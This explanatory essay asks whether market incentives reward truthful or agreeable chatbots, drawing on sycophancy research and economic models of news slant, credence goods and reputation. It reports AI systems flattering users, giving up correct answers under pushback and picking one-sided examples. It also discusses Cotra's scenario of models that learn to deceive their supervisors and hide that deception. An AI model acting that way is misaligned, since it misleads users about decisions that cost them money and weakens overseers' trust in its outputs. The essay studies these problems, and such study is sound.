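# Whether commercial incentives reward truthful AI or agreeable AI

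## What would it mean for the market to reward truth or agreement?

Companies build and run most of the AI chatbots that people use, and each company shapes how its chatbot responds when a user is mistaken or hopes for praise. The debate over commercial incentives is about whether a company earns more from a chatbot that tells people the truth or from one that tells them what they would like to hear.

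The answer affects many people. ChatGPT alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, more than 100 million of them paying, as Faisal reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026).

### Truth, agreement and warmth

Suppose a user wants to leave a salaried job and sell home-cooked lunches to offices. Each lunch will sell for $9 and will cost $11 to make and deliver. The user describes the plan to a chatbot and asks whether it is any good. The chatbot could respond in at least four ways:

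- True and warm: "I can see how much care went into the menu. The trouble is the price. You lose $2 on every lunch, so more customers would mean bigger losses. Could you charge $14?"
- True and cold: "No. You lose $2 on every lunch."
- False and flattering: "This is a brilliant plan and you're a born entrepreneur. Go for it!"
- Evasive: "Plenty of people buy lunch at work. Start with a few regular customers and ask them to spread the word."

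A truthful AI avoids stating falsehoods, whatever its users or owners would like to hear. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguish this from honesty, which requires a system to state only what it believes. They prefer truthfulness as a standard partly because an outsider can check a statement against the world without first settling what it means for a machine to believe something. They also worry that if false statements bring rewards, an honesty rule would favour systems that come to believe the falsehoods. No system can be right about everything, so they propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

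Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the facts warrant. Not every false answer is sycophantic, since some come from ignorance. In ancient Athens, the word referred to people who used false accusations for personal advantage, according to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025). Most AI researchers now use it to describe a pattern in a system's answers, without implying a motive.

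*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they differed widely over which behaviours count as sycophantic. The clearest case was a chatbot that abandons a correct answer after the user pushes back.

It is hard to say whether the evasive answer about the lunches is sycophantic. On a scale from −3 to +3, the experts rated subtle support for a user's position, such as selective evidence, about as sycophantic as open support (1.20 and 1.13). For behaviour towards the user as a person, open flattery and validation averaged 1.15, but subtler forms, such as a deferential tone or softened feedback, averaged only 0.14. Experts would therefore probably call the evasive answer sycophantic if they read it as support for the plan, but might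 not if they read it as tact. The answer also contains no false statement, so a company could remove every falsehood from its product and still leave this user heading for a loss.

An agreeable answer sides with the user or praises them, and it may be true or false. If the lunches cost $5 to make and deliver, "yes, the price works" would be both agreeable and true. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this, with *c* as the user's claim, *y* as the chatbot's answer and *y\** as the correct answer. The chatbot agrees when *y* = *c* and is correct when *y* = *y\**. If the user is right, *c* = *y\**, so the same answer is both agreeable and correct. The chatbot has to choose between truth and agreement only when *c* ≠ *y\**.

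Praise creates a second conflict, because a user can be right and still want more praise than the achievement deserves. A later paper, *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), measures the excess as max(0, *P* − *W*), where *P* is the praise a response contains and *W* is the praise the situation warrants. *W* rises when a contribution is better than one would expect from that person. For example, "Great work!" suits a five-year-old who solves a simple sum but is excessive for an engineer who solves the same one.

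By this measure, 12.0% of responses from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15.1% from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 contained excessive praise. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 0.3% on chemistry questions but 41.9% on moral reasoning, where there is no answer key. The threshold for "excessive" is a matter of judgement, and two experienced schoolteachers who labelled responses independently agreed only moderately with the researchers. Even so, a gap that large suggests that undue praise occurs mostly where users would struggle to notice it.

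Warmth is a friendly, caring tone. It is separate from agreement, and a warm answer can tell an unwelcome truth, as the first answer about the lunches does. But training a model to be warmer can also make it more agreeable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had a model rewrite several thousand chatbot responses in a warmer style with the same content, then trained five language models on the rewrites. The warm models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by about 7 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user's message included a mistaken belief. Three models trained on cold rewrites of the same responses stayed about as accurate as before or improved, so retraining alone is unlikely to have caused the drop in accuracy.

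Researchers can still vary agreement on its own. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared chatbots that had identical instructions on tone and differed only in how they responded to people's views. This control matters for the commercial question because customers who choose a chatbot that is both warm and sycophantic may be paying for the warmth and only putting up with the errors.

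### What counts as a reward

The market could reward a chatbot for being truthful or agreeable in several ways. Either trait may attract new users, raise engagement (how much and how often people use the chatbot), or raise retention (the share of users or subscribers who are still there after a given period). It may also bring in revenue from individual subscriptions, business contracts, or advertising, or raise the price investors put on the company. These rewards usually rise and fall together, but they can diverge.

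OpenAI has a stake in all of them. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, business products and usage-based fees, which other firms pay to build on its models. Advertising reached an annualised pace of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. By July 2026 the company had more than two million business customers, according to CTV News. Yet only about one in twelve weekly ChatGPT users pays. The rest reward the company indirectly by seeing advertisements, perhaps subscribing later, and adding to the user count it publicises. Itdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users* reports that OpenAI announced that figure in February 2026 while raising $110 billion from investors including Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia. The timing doesn't prove that investors were paying for user numbers, but a user count doesn't measure how many of the answers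 were true.

The people on the different sides of these transactions may also want different things. Take the lunch seller again:

- The user may want encouragement tonight and, a year from now, wish that someone had pointed out the $2 loss.
- If a bank pays for the chatbot so that its loan officers can screen business plans, the bank wants the loss found, even if the officer who likes the plan would enjoy being told it is sound.
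- An advertiser that sells catering equipment gains if the user goes ahead.
- The developer gains if the user comes back tomorrow, and loses if the user later blames the chatbot and warns others off it.

The advertiser in this example may have no influence over the answer. The conflict is sharper when the chatbot itself does the selling. Evans and colleagues describe an AI system that sells products by choosing whichever statements seem likely to lead to a sale. Unless truth is also a criterion, nothing in that process favours true statements over false ones.

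### How a company updates a chatbot

For any of these rewards to change what a chatbot tells people, they have to reach the process by which the company updates it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes that process as it stood in May 2025:

1. The company starts with a raw language model, which has learned from a large body of text but is not yet an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. The model first learns from examples of good answers.
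2. The model then writes answers of its own, and reward signals score them. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some signals concern correctness, helpfulness or safety. Another kind, the user feedback signal, comes from what users do, such as clicking thumbs up or picking one of two answers.
3. Staff run the candidate model through fixed sets of test questions and safety checks, and experienced testers spend time talking to it.
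4. An A/B test gives a small number of users the new version at random, and the company compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. It looks at thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
5. The company weighs the results and decides whether to release the new version to everyone.

OpenAI went through this cycle five times with GPT-4o in the year after its May 2024 launch, so a product's manner can change several times under the same name.

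User preferences influence a model twice, first as a score in training and then in the test before release. A thumbs-up or a good test result earns the company nothing directly. It matters commercially as evidence of whether users will stay or pay, but that evidence can be misleading. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, although users in the A/B test had seemed to like it.

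### What each hypothesis predicts

Truth and agreement coincide whenever the user is right and wants no more praise than they deserve, so most ordinary success is little evidence of which one the market rewards. A chatbot that solves harder equations than last year's will win customers in either case. To distinguish the two, we need cases where pleasing the user and informing the user require different answers.

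| Evidence | If the market rewards truth | If the market rewards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What users choose | Users who are wrong prefer the chatbot that corrects them, and go on using and paying for it | Users who are wrong prefer the chatbot that sides with them, and go on using and paying for it |
| What companies ship | Versions that correct users do well in A/B tests, and companies release them | Agreeable versions do well in A/B tests, and companies release them unless something other than sales gets in the way |
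| How models change over time | Sycophancy falls as companies compete, even when nobody is making a fuss about it | Sycophancy persists or grows, and falls mainly after scandals, lawsuits or new rules |
| Where the money comes from | Revenue depends on customers who can detect errors and who bear the cost of them | Revenue depends on keeping people coming back, whether or not the answers were right |

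Many experts lean towards the right-hand column of the first row. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses. The survey recorded informed opinion and did not measure what users do.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, distinguish whether users demand more sycophancy from whether companies are supplying more of it. Participants in their experiment found a chatbot with extra sycophancy less useful and less enjoyable than the standard version, but the standard version was already sycophantic. This suggests a possibility that the table leaves out: users may want only some validation, and existing products may already provide close to the amount they like best. If so, a company could lose customers by making its chatbot either more or less sycophantic. Comparing gross flattery with mild flattery would then reveal little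 about whether users prefer mild flattery to none.

Evidence about how sycophantic companies' models are, and how that changes over time, depends heavily on the test used. Ye and colleagues note that SycEval, which tests whether models give way when users dispute facts, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers. ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing when people ask for advice, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. In 2025 experiments, Vennemeyer and colleagues intervened inside a model to increase or decrease its agreement with false claims while barely affecting its praise, and vice versa. A company could therefore truthfully announce that its chatbot now resists false claims even if it flatters people as much as ever.

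The reason for a change also matters. If a company makes its chatbot less agreeable because subscribers are leaving or business customers are complaining, that is evidence that the market rewards truth. If it does so because its own staff object, and loses some users as a result, the improvement is real but the market did not reward it. Fear of a lawsuit is harder to classify, because damages are a commercial cost but a court or legislature imposes them.

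The two hypotheses could each be right about revenue from different customers. The bank that screens loan applications has a direct reason to pay for the answer "you lose $2 on every lunch", since its own money would fund the lunches. It is much less clear whether the person who thought of the business would pay for that answer.

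## Why did people in the early 2020s doubt that the market would deliver truthful AI?

Evans and colleagues published *Truthful AI* in October 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. GPT-3, one of the best language models of the day, would tell people that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Mistakes like that did little harm, because GPT-3 was wrong so often that most people knew not to rely on it. Evans and colleagues expected its successors to be far more believable and wanted people to start working out standards of truthfulness before those models arrived. One objection was that the market would set the standards, so nobody else would need to.

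### The case for the market, and the doubts

The objection is that customers will want AI they can believe, so companies can make money by supplying it. Companies would then compete to make their systems more truthful and to demonstrate this to customers. The demonstrations would make customers more aware of truthfulness and keener to have it, which would intensify the competition. If the cycle ran for long enough, most systems would meet a high standard.

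Evans and colleagues thought the market could deliver truthful AI but didn't think anyone should count on it. That outcome depends on customers strongly preferring truth, and the researchers doubted they would unless society already expected AI to be truthful. Chatbots also differ in many ways, so truthfulness may not stand out when people choose between them.

The customer may also be someone other than the person who reads the answers, such as a firm that buys a chatbot to sell its catering equipment. Evans and colleagues describe a plausible future in which such buyers think it is normal to put their own goals ahead of truth, and consider it foolish or moralistic to pay for a system that refuses to lie for them.

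Even if customers do want truth, they gave three reasons why companies might supply too little of it:

- **Research on truthfulness is a public good.** A company that discovers how to make models more truthful pays for the research, but others can use the result. Evans and colleagues note that other groups often replicated leading AI results within months. The same is true of much AI research that companies fund generously, though, so this is a reason to expect less work on truthfulness than would be ideal, and not a reason to expect little.
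- **Some of the benefits go to third parties.** When a chatbot proves reliable, people may become readier to believe other chatbots, including those of competitors. The company can't charge for that. Evans and colleagues guessed that truthfulness standards might be worth tens of billions of dollars a year by 2030, but they didn't estimate how much of this companies could capture.
- **Customers can't detect every falsehood.** They therefore can't easily pay to avoid the ones they miss. The lunch seller can check the arithmetic behind a $2 loss, but would struggle to check a claim about how many local office workers want home-cooked food. Personalised conversation makes this harder, because a system could tell experts the truth and tell falsehoods to the people who know least. The experts would then never see the falsehoods they could have exposed.

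The problem of detection probably matters most for agreeable answers, since people have little reason to check an answer they were hoping for.

### How good is the comparison with corruption?

Evans and colleagues support their doubts by comparing lying with corruption. Both benefit at least one party while harming society, and both break fairly clear rules. The amount of corruption varies greatly between countries, and in many of them the norms against it are weak, even though customers would presumably rather deal with companies that aren't corrupt. If markets haven't minimised corruption, we shouldn't assume that they will minimise AI lies.

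Companies compete for customers in corrupt countries as well as in clean ones, so competition alone is unlikely to explain why some are more corrupt than others. Courts, newspapers and public expectations probably explain more of the difference. That fits the claim that markets reward truthfulness most reliably where social norms already demand it.

But a market can punish an untruthful chatbot more easily than it can punish some forms of corruption. If an official demands a bribe for a building permit, the applicant usually can't go to a rival office, whereas a chatbot user can switch to a competitor in minutes. Bribes are also secret, while a chatbot talks to millions of people, and any journalist or competitor can question it and publish the answers. Evans and colleagues themselves expected that checking AI systems for truthfulness could be much cheaper than checking people.

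Flattery is harder to curb than bribery because people who receive undeserved praise may enjoy it and never find out that it was undeserved, whereas people who have to pay a bribe know about it and resent it. Bribery is also illegal almost everywhere, but no comparable rule forbids calling a bad business plan brilliant. The comparison with bribery is therefore probably too pessimistic about plain factual errors and not pessimistic enough about flattery.

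### What exactly did they predict?

Evans and colleagues predicted that market forces would probably create some incentives for truthfulness, but that companies might still supply less of it than would be best for society. This prediction could hold even if chatbots became more truthful every year and accurate ones sold well. Strong evidence against it would be an industry that reached high standards of truthfulness and kept to them without help from norms or laws.

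Their paper's examples of harmful falsehoods include scams, propaganda and exploitative sales tactics, which serve whoever deploys the system. The paper does not predict flattery in particular, and it describes white lies as a benefit that truthful AI would have to give up. A truthful system couldn't make someone feel better about a bad haircut by praising it. It could decline to comment, but it would have to do so consistently, or people would learn what its silence meant.

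Evans and colleagues came closer to describing flattery when they discussed training. Judging whether a statement is true is slower and harder than judging whether it is witty or appealing. If a company trains a system to get clicks or sales, the system may learn to produce appealing falsehoods, even if nobody intended this. The company might have little incentive to fix the problem while clicks or sales were high. Evans and colleagues also suggested that average users tend to rate bold claims more highly, which could lead a system to overstate the evidence in a scientific literature review. This isn't quite a prediction of sycophancy, though, because a bold claim needn't be one that the user wants to hear.

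### Early warnings about pleasing answers

A month earlier, Cotra (2021) raised the narrower worry about systems that seek approval, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. Cotra asks the reader to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and must hire an adult to run it, without seeing résumés or checking references. The applicants include "saints", who want to help, "schemers", who want the company's wealth and power for their own purposes, and "sycophants", who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. The child can't tell which business strategies are good, and could easily hire a sycophant whose terrible strategy sounds sensible.

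The child represents the people who train a powerful AI model, and the hiring process represents training. Human evaluators reward the model for actions that seem useful. If they can't distinguish actions that do what they really want from actions that merely look good, both earn the same reward. For example, a model that advises on investments might learn to put clients' money into Ponzi schemes, because the returns appear excellent. A model that writes news might learn to invent outrageous stories, because more people read them.

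Cotra was mainly worried about very capable future systems that would deceive the people supervising them, which is a more serious problem than a chatbot praising a bad poem. She feared that punishing such a system might teach it to hide its deception better. But the same training process could also produce ordinary flattery whenever evaluators mistake the flattery for a good answer. Cold Takes' *Appendices*, written for Cotra's 2022 follow-up, add that people may see the softer ways of playing to their biases and still not recognise them as bad.

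In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) gave an early warning that developers might train AI on naive customer feedback. She predicted that this would tend to create systems that "tell people what they want to hear" and reinforce their existing beliefs and misconceptions, even if the developers didn't mean to manipulate anybody. She recommended that developers avoid this kind of training.

Barnes also explained why developers would be tempted to train AI to engage or persuade people. A developer can find out quickly whether a conversation engaged or persuaded someone, while it can take far longer to find out whether advice was any good. Developers can also collect the quick feedback in bulk. She calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats with an AI.

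In one of Barnes's scenarios, an assistant gives correct, relevant information about things the user can check, and generally sounds wise. The user comes to trust it on things they can't check, lets it filter their news, and ends up locked in to the product. Barnes put the chance at about 30% that this would become technically possible well before AI could make long-term strategic plans, though she called her numbers "very made-up". In this scenario the market rewards truth, because accuracy wins the customer, but that doesn't protect the customer on questions where errors are hard to notice.

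Others expected customers to choose AI that agreed with them. In the online discussion of the paper by Evans and colleagues, one reader argued that even if governments stayed out of it, individual choice would lead to a separate set of AI and internet products for each major ideology. Most people don't agree completely with any ideology, so they would have to put up with some propaganda they disliked.

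### Training and markets are separate questions

Cotra made a claim about training, while Evans and colleagues made one about markets, and either could be true without the other. A charity with no customers could produce a sycophantic model by training it on volunteers' ratings. A company could do the same and lose subscribers as a result, which would give it a strong commercial reason to fix the problem. Another company could produce a truthful chatbot by paying experts to score every answer for accuracy, then lose its users to a more flattering competitor.

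The two claims combine when customers provide the reward signal, as in Barnes's warning. Suppose the lunch seller gives a thumbs up to "This is a brilliant plan" and a thumbs down to "You lose $2 on every lunch". The company learns what this customer likes and may train its next model to produce more of it. If the seller goes ahead, loses money and cancels the subscription six months later, the company learns that giving this customer answers they liked did not keep their business, but it may already have used the thumbs up in training.

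Market incentives influence how the company responds to the cancellation, but if it tries to produce a more truthful model, its success depends on training.

### What did the optimists say?

Hilton (2022), in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, was fairly optimistic about both the commercial value of truthful models and the prospects for training them. Hilton worked at OpenAI on WebGPT, an early attempt at a more truthful language model. He described making models more truthful as "economically valuable", and listed this as a possible drawback because it could attract more investment into building larger AI systems. He also thought that training on human judgements would probably make models much more truthful in the short term, although WebGPT was already showing signs of the method's limits.

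Hilton proposed a target for the next few years that AI systems in ordinary use should avoid negligent falsehoods in 99.9% of their unhedged claims. He expected this to take a lot of work but no fundamental insights. If he was right, companies wouldn't need an especially large reward to make the effort worthwhile. Evans and colleagues likewise described a "rosy scenario" in which modest changes to training make models impressively truthful without making them less useful.

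But Hilton doubted that people outside the alignment community (researchers who try to make AI systems do what people intend) would soon focus on errors that a system should have been able to recognise. A company can reduce a model's overall error rate by giving it more knowledge, and customers will probably notice. But more knowledge may not stop a chatbot from giving up a correct answer when the user objects.

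In *AMA on Truthful AI* (2021), an online question-and-answer session, a reader expected AI systems to say so many false things that people would learn to distrust them. An author answering questions thought this was overconfident. Systems that constantly produce blatant falsehoods aren't very useful, so most applications give developers a practical reason to make them fairly truthful about uncontroversial topics. On controversial or uncertain topics, however, the author saw pressure for systems "to not stray far from the beliefs of the intended audience". This suggests that usefulness could push the same product towards truth on some questions and towards agreement on others.

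Cotra describes unnamed optimists, who mostly made arguments about training. They expected that a model rewarded for honest answers to questions people could check would probably also be honest about questions they couldn't. They thought developers could reward some models for exposing the bad behaviour of others, and would have many chances to practise on milder versions of the problem. They also thought people were unlikely to deploy a model that had a significant chance of pursuing the wrong goals. Pessimists replied that the benefits of using such models would be so large that companies that used them would outcompete those that didn't. Cotra leaned towards the pessimists but called her own view "fairly unstable".

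Barnes gave a reason for caution about her own warning. She had the impression that past worries about a decline in society's ability to reason had usually been wrong. For example, she thought social media probably hadn't increased political polarisation.

### When did they think the market would work?

Evans and colleagues named two conditions under which market forces would most reliably encourage truthful AI. People must already expect AI to be truthful, and truthfulness must be noticeable and important enough to affect which system customers choose. Market forces encourage truthfulness less than they thought if both conditions hold and companies still sell systems that readily state falsehoods, and more than they thought if companies reach high standards without these conditions.

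Their other arguments suggest two more things that would help:

- **Somebody checks on the customer's behalf.** They proposed certifiers to test systems before release, adjudicators to rule on disputed statements, and organisations that would try to make deployed systems state falsehoods and then publish the results. Voluntary certification would still depend on customers wanting it. These checks would also miss the evasive answer about the lunches.
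- **A few companies control what reaches the public.** An app store could require certification because its owner wanted to protect the store's reputation, even if most users never thought about truthfulness. Where many developers can build convincing systems and sell them freely, strong demand for AI that lies would lead some of them to supply it.

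## When does a seller profit from telling customers what they want to hear?

Evans and colleagues thought the market would reward truthfulness most reliably where customers noticed and cared about it. Economists have studied similar problems in older markets, including newspapers and car repairs. In their models, a seller might tell customers what they want to hear for several reasons, and competition removes only some of those reasons.

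### Customers who enjoy agreement

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models newspapers whose readers like to see their beliefs confirmed. The newspapers slant the news by choosing which facts to include, not by printing falsehoods.

Suppose unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new rate without the old one, and quotes an economist who blames the government. Another runs "Turnaround in Sight", mentions a rise of just 0.2 points without giving the rate, and quotes a strategist who thinks it's a good time to buy shares. Nothing in either story is false. The evasive answer to the lunch seller works the same way, since it only leaves out the $2 loss.

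In the model, a newspaper receives data *d* and reports *n* = *d* + *s*, where *s* is the slant. A reader who believes *b* and pays a price *P* gets a benefit of

*U* = *ū* − *χs*² − *φ*(*n* − *b*)² − *P*

Here *ū* is the basic value of reading the news, *χ* is how much the reader dislikes slant, and *φ* is how much they dislike news that contradicts their beliefs. The slant that pleases this reader most is

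*s* = (*b* − *d*) × *φ*/(*χ* + *φ*)

The report is then a weighted average of the data and the reader's belief. For example, if the reader expects the economy to grow by 4%, the data show 1%, and *φ* equals *χ*, the story that pleases the reader most gives the impression of 2.5% growth.

If readers want only information (*φ* = 0), even a monopolist reports the plain data, and competition only lowers the price. If all readers share the same bias, competition again lowers the price, but both newspapers slant exactly as much as the monopolist did. A newspaper couldn't win customers by switching to the plain data, because its readers would like it less.

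When readers disagree with each other, competition can make the slant worse. Suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. A monopoly newspaper that wants to sell to everybody slants towards 0. Two competing newspapers slant towards −1.5 and 1.5, which is more extreme than any reader's beliefs. They move apart to reduce price competition, so that both can charge more.

Competition helps a reader who buys both newspapers to piece together the whole story, because each prints the facts that the other leaves out. Mullainathan and Shleifer concluded that accuracy depends more on the diversity of readers than on competition itself.

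In this model, it matters little whether readers later find out the truth, because they already have a fair idea of how slanted each newspaper is and buy it anyway. Feedback would matter only if it increased their dislike of slant (*χ*). Someone about to invest their savings in a lunch business should have a higher *χ* than someone casually reading about a foreign country, so we should expect less flattery where users know that a wrong answer will cost them money.

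It is unclear how closely chatbot users resemble these readers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated themselves 13% more likely to return to a sycophantic model, but the participants Conlon and Schwardmann studied did not want extra sycophancy.

### Customers who want the truth but reward agreement

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) shows that a source can profit from agreeing with its audience even if nobody enjoys agreement. The argument starts from the fact that people use their existing beliefs to judge which sources are good. This is often sensible. For example, a new thermometer that reads 40°C during a snowstorm is probably faulty.

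Suppose a user is 80% sure of some claim X and asks a chatbot they have never used before. As far as they know, the chatbot is equally likely to be an expert that is always right or a guesser that flips a coin. From the user's point of view, an expert has an 80% chance of saying X and a guesser has a 50% chance. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the chatbot is an expert becomes:

- (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 62% if it says X
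- (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 29% if it says not-X

After hearing not-X, this user lowers their confidence in X from 80% to 57%, so they aren't vain or closed-minded. But they also think less of the chatbot and may not renew their subscription.

Now suppose the company knows that X is false and wants its chatbot to look like an expert. If the user never learns the truth, saying X gives the chatbot a better reputation (62%, against 29% for saying not-X). If the user does learn the truth, the chatbot's reputation rises to 67% if it said not-X and falls to zero if it said X, because experts are never wrong. On average, telling the truth gives the chatbot a better reputation if the user has more than about a 33% chance of finding out.

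That threshold assumes that the user takes answers at face value. A user who suspected the chatbot of agreeing just to be safe would give it less credit for agreeing. Customers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's full model make this adjustment, but some bias remains.

Competition helps more in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model than in Mullainathan and Shleifer's. Customers in their model want the truth, so a competitor that reports it can expose a source that didn't. Gentzkow and Shapiro expected little bias in weather forecasts and sports results, where the audience soon sees what happened, and more in coverage of foreign wars or the effects of tax policy.

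*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) describes a related problem inside firms. A manager asks a worker to investigate something but can't measure the quality of his work directly, so she compares his report with her own impression and pays him more when they match. This encourages the worker to investigate carefully, because careful reports match more often. But if he has some idea of what the manager thinks, he will also shift his report towards her opinion. Stronger rewards for matching increase effort but reduce honesty, so the firm may choose weaker ones.

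Hiring more workers to compete for the manager's approval probably wouldn't help, since they would all try to match the manager's opinion. It would help a great deal if the firm could later see whether the advice worked and pay workers according to the result, because they would then have no reason to copy the manager.

Chatbot users often state their opinion in their first message, so a chatbot can agree with them much more easily than the worker in Prendergast's model, who has to guess what the manager thinks.

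### Customers who never find out

Buyers cannot judge the quality of some products even after using them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) calls these credence goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts them with clothes, which people can inspect before buying, and wine, which people can judge after drinking it.

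Car repairs are a standard example of a credence good. If a mechanic replaces three parts and the car runs again, the driver can't tell whether replacing one would have been enough. Advice can be a credence good too. If a lunch business fails, its owner may blame the location or the weather and never learn that a better adviser would have spotted the problem.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) surveys the conditions under which markets deter experts from cheating. Under fairly strong assumptions about customers, it can be enough that either customers can verify which service they received or the expert is liable if the problem persists.

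Neither safeguard works well for chatbots. Users can read an entire answer without knowing what a more careful one would have included, and a chatbot subscription doesn't normally entitle the lunch seller to compensation for a bad business plan.

*Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997) offers a more hopeful model, in which markets without fraud can exist even for credence goods. Customers can use prices and market shares to work out whether a seller would gain by cheating, and avoid the sellers who would. For example, a mechanic who earns the same profit from every repair has no reason to recommend an unnecessary one. Chatbot users can see the price of a subscription, but they can infer little from it about whether the company gains from flattering them.

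Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested the theory in a laboratory game in which people played buyers and sellers. Making sellers liable for inadequate service improved outcomes considerably. Competition lowered prices and increased the number of sales, but it didn't make the market more efficient when sellers weren't liable. Letting sellers build a reputation had little effect. The game was much simpler than the market for chatbots, but the results count against the idea that competition alone will protect customers who can't judge what they are buying.

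Flattery may be even harder to detect than an unnecessary repair, because a flattering chatbot can supply evidence that the user was right. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) modelled a user who tells a chatbot their hypothesis and gets examples in return. The user gradually approaches the truth if the examples are a fair sample of the world. But if the chatbot picks examples that fit the hypothesis, and the user mistakes them for a fair sample, the user becomes more confident without getting any closer to the truth, even if they reason perfectly from what they see.

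In a later experiment, 557 people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Someone who guessed "each number goes up by two" might next see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. Of the people who used unmodified GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers.

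When the researchers told the chatbot to validate people enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, so the choice of examples probably did more harm than the praise. The task was artificial, since people don't usually ask a chatbot to invent sequences. But the lunch seller might well ask for examples of successful home-cooking businesses, get five true stories, and feel more confident.

Warning users about flattery may not fully protect them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models users who know that a chatbot may flatter them, and chatbots that state only truths. According to The Decoder, each condition greatly reduced the risk that users would spiral into false beliefs, but neither eliminated it. A truthful chatbot can still choose which truths to mention, as the slanted newspapers do.

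### Customers who might come back

When customers can eventually judge quality, a seller may stay honest to keep their business. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing customers is enough by itself to keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court enforces promises and that managers don't value honesty for its own sake. A firm can promise high quality and deliver something cheaper to make, but all customers find out by the next period and stop buying its high-quality product.

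Even perfect detection of cheating doesn't guarantee honesty. At the perfectly competitive price, an honest firm only covers its costs, so it has no future profits to lose and does better by cheating once. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality, so nobody supplies the better product.

Klein and Leffler's solution is a price high enough to make future sales worth protecting. Suppose an honest firm earns *H* in every period, a cheating firm earns *C* once, and the interest rate per period is *r*. Honesty pays if

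*C*/*H* < (1 + *r*)/*r*

At an interest rate of 5%, the firm stays honest unless cheating earns at least 21 times as much as one period of honest trade. Investments that a firm can't resell, such as advertising for its brand, can also reassure customers, because the firm would lose the value of those investments if it cheated.

The threat is weaker when customers don't share information, when they forget, or when new customers who haven't heard about the cheating keep arriving. A fast-growing chatbot company may therefore have less to fear, since many of its customers are new.

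Suppose a company earns a margin of $10 a month from each subscriber. If its chatbot is honest, 90% of subscribers stay each month, so the expected value of a new subscriber is $10/(1 − 0.90) = $100. If the chatbot is flattering, a share *c* of subscribers catch it misleading them each month and leave, while 93% of the rest stay. The expected value of a new subscriber is then $10/(1 − 0.93 × (1 − *c*)).

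| Subscribers who catch the flattery each month | Subscribers who stay each month | Value per subscriber, flattering chatbot | Value per subscriber, honest chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.0% | $143 | $100 |
| 1% | 92.1% | $126 | $100 |
| 3.2% | 90.0% | $100 | $100 |
| 5% | 88.4% | $86 | $100 |
| 10% | 83.7% | $61 | $100 |

Flattery is profitable only if fewer than about 3.2% of subscribers notice it each month. At that rate, a subscriber who would otherwise have stayed for a year has about a one-in-three chance of noticing it during that year.

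These numbers are sensitive to the assumptions. If flattery raised monthly retention only to 91%, the threshold would fall to about 1.1%. The threshold would be higher if some people stayed after noticing the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who stopped having conversations with a chatbot after noticing sycophancy but kept using it for practical tasks. If half of those who noticed the flattery carried on as before, the threshold would double to about 6.5%. The example also leaves out the possibility that people who leave may warn their friends, which would make flattery less profitable.

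The example also shows why Klein and Leffler worried about low prices. Suppose honest answers cost more to produce, perhaps because the company pays experts to check them, and flattery saves $1 per subscriber each month. Flattery is then more profitable up to a catch rate of about 4.3%. If a price war cuts both margins by $8, the honest chatbot earns $2 a month and the flattering one $3. The threshold rises to about 8.6% because the company has less future profit to lose but still saves $1 by flattering.

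Whether flattery is profitable therefore depends largely on how easily customers can check what they hear and how much repeat business the company loses when they discover a problem. More competition discourages flattery if rivals expose errors or give dissatisfied customers somewhere to go, but it can also reduce the profits that make a good reputation valuable. The main exception is a customer who recognises flattery and likes it anyway, as Mullainathan and Shleifer's readers might, and so has no reason to leave.

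### How chatbots differ from newspapers

A chatbot can slant each answer towards the person who asked, whereas a newspaper has to print the same story for all its readers. Each user is in effect a separate audience, which resembles Mullainathan and Shleifer's case in which all readers share the same belief and competition lowers the price but doesn't change the slant. Personalisation removes one reason for extremism, though, because a company that can please each user separately doesn't need to take a position more extreme than that user's own to stand out.

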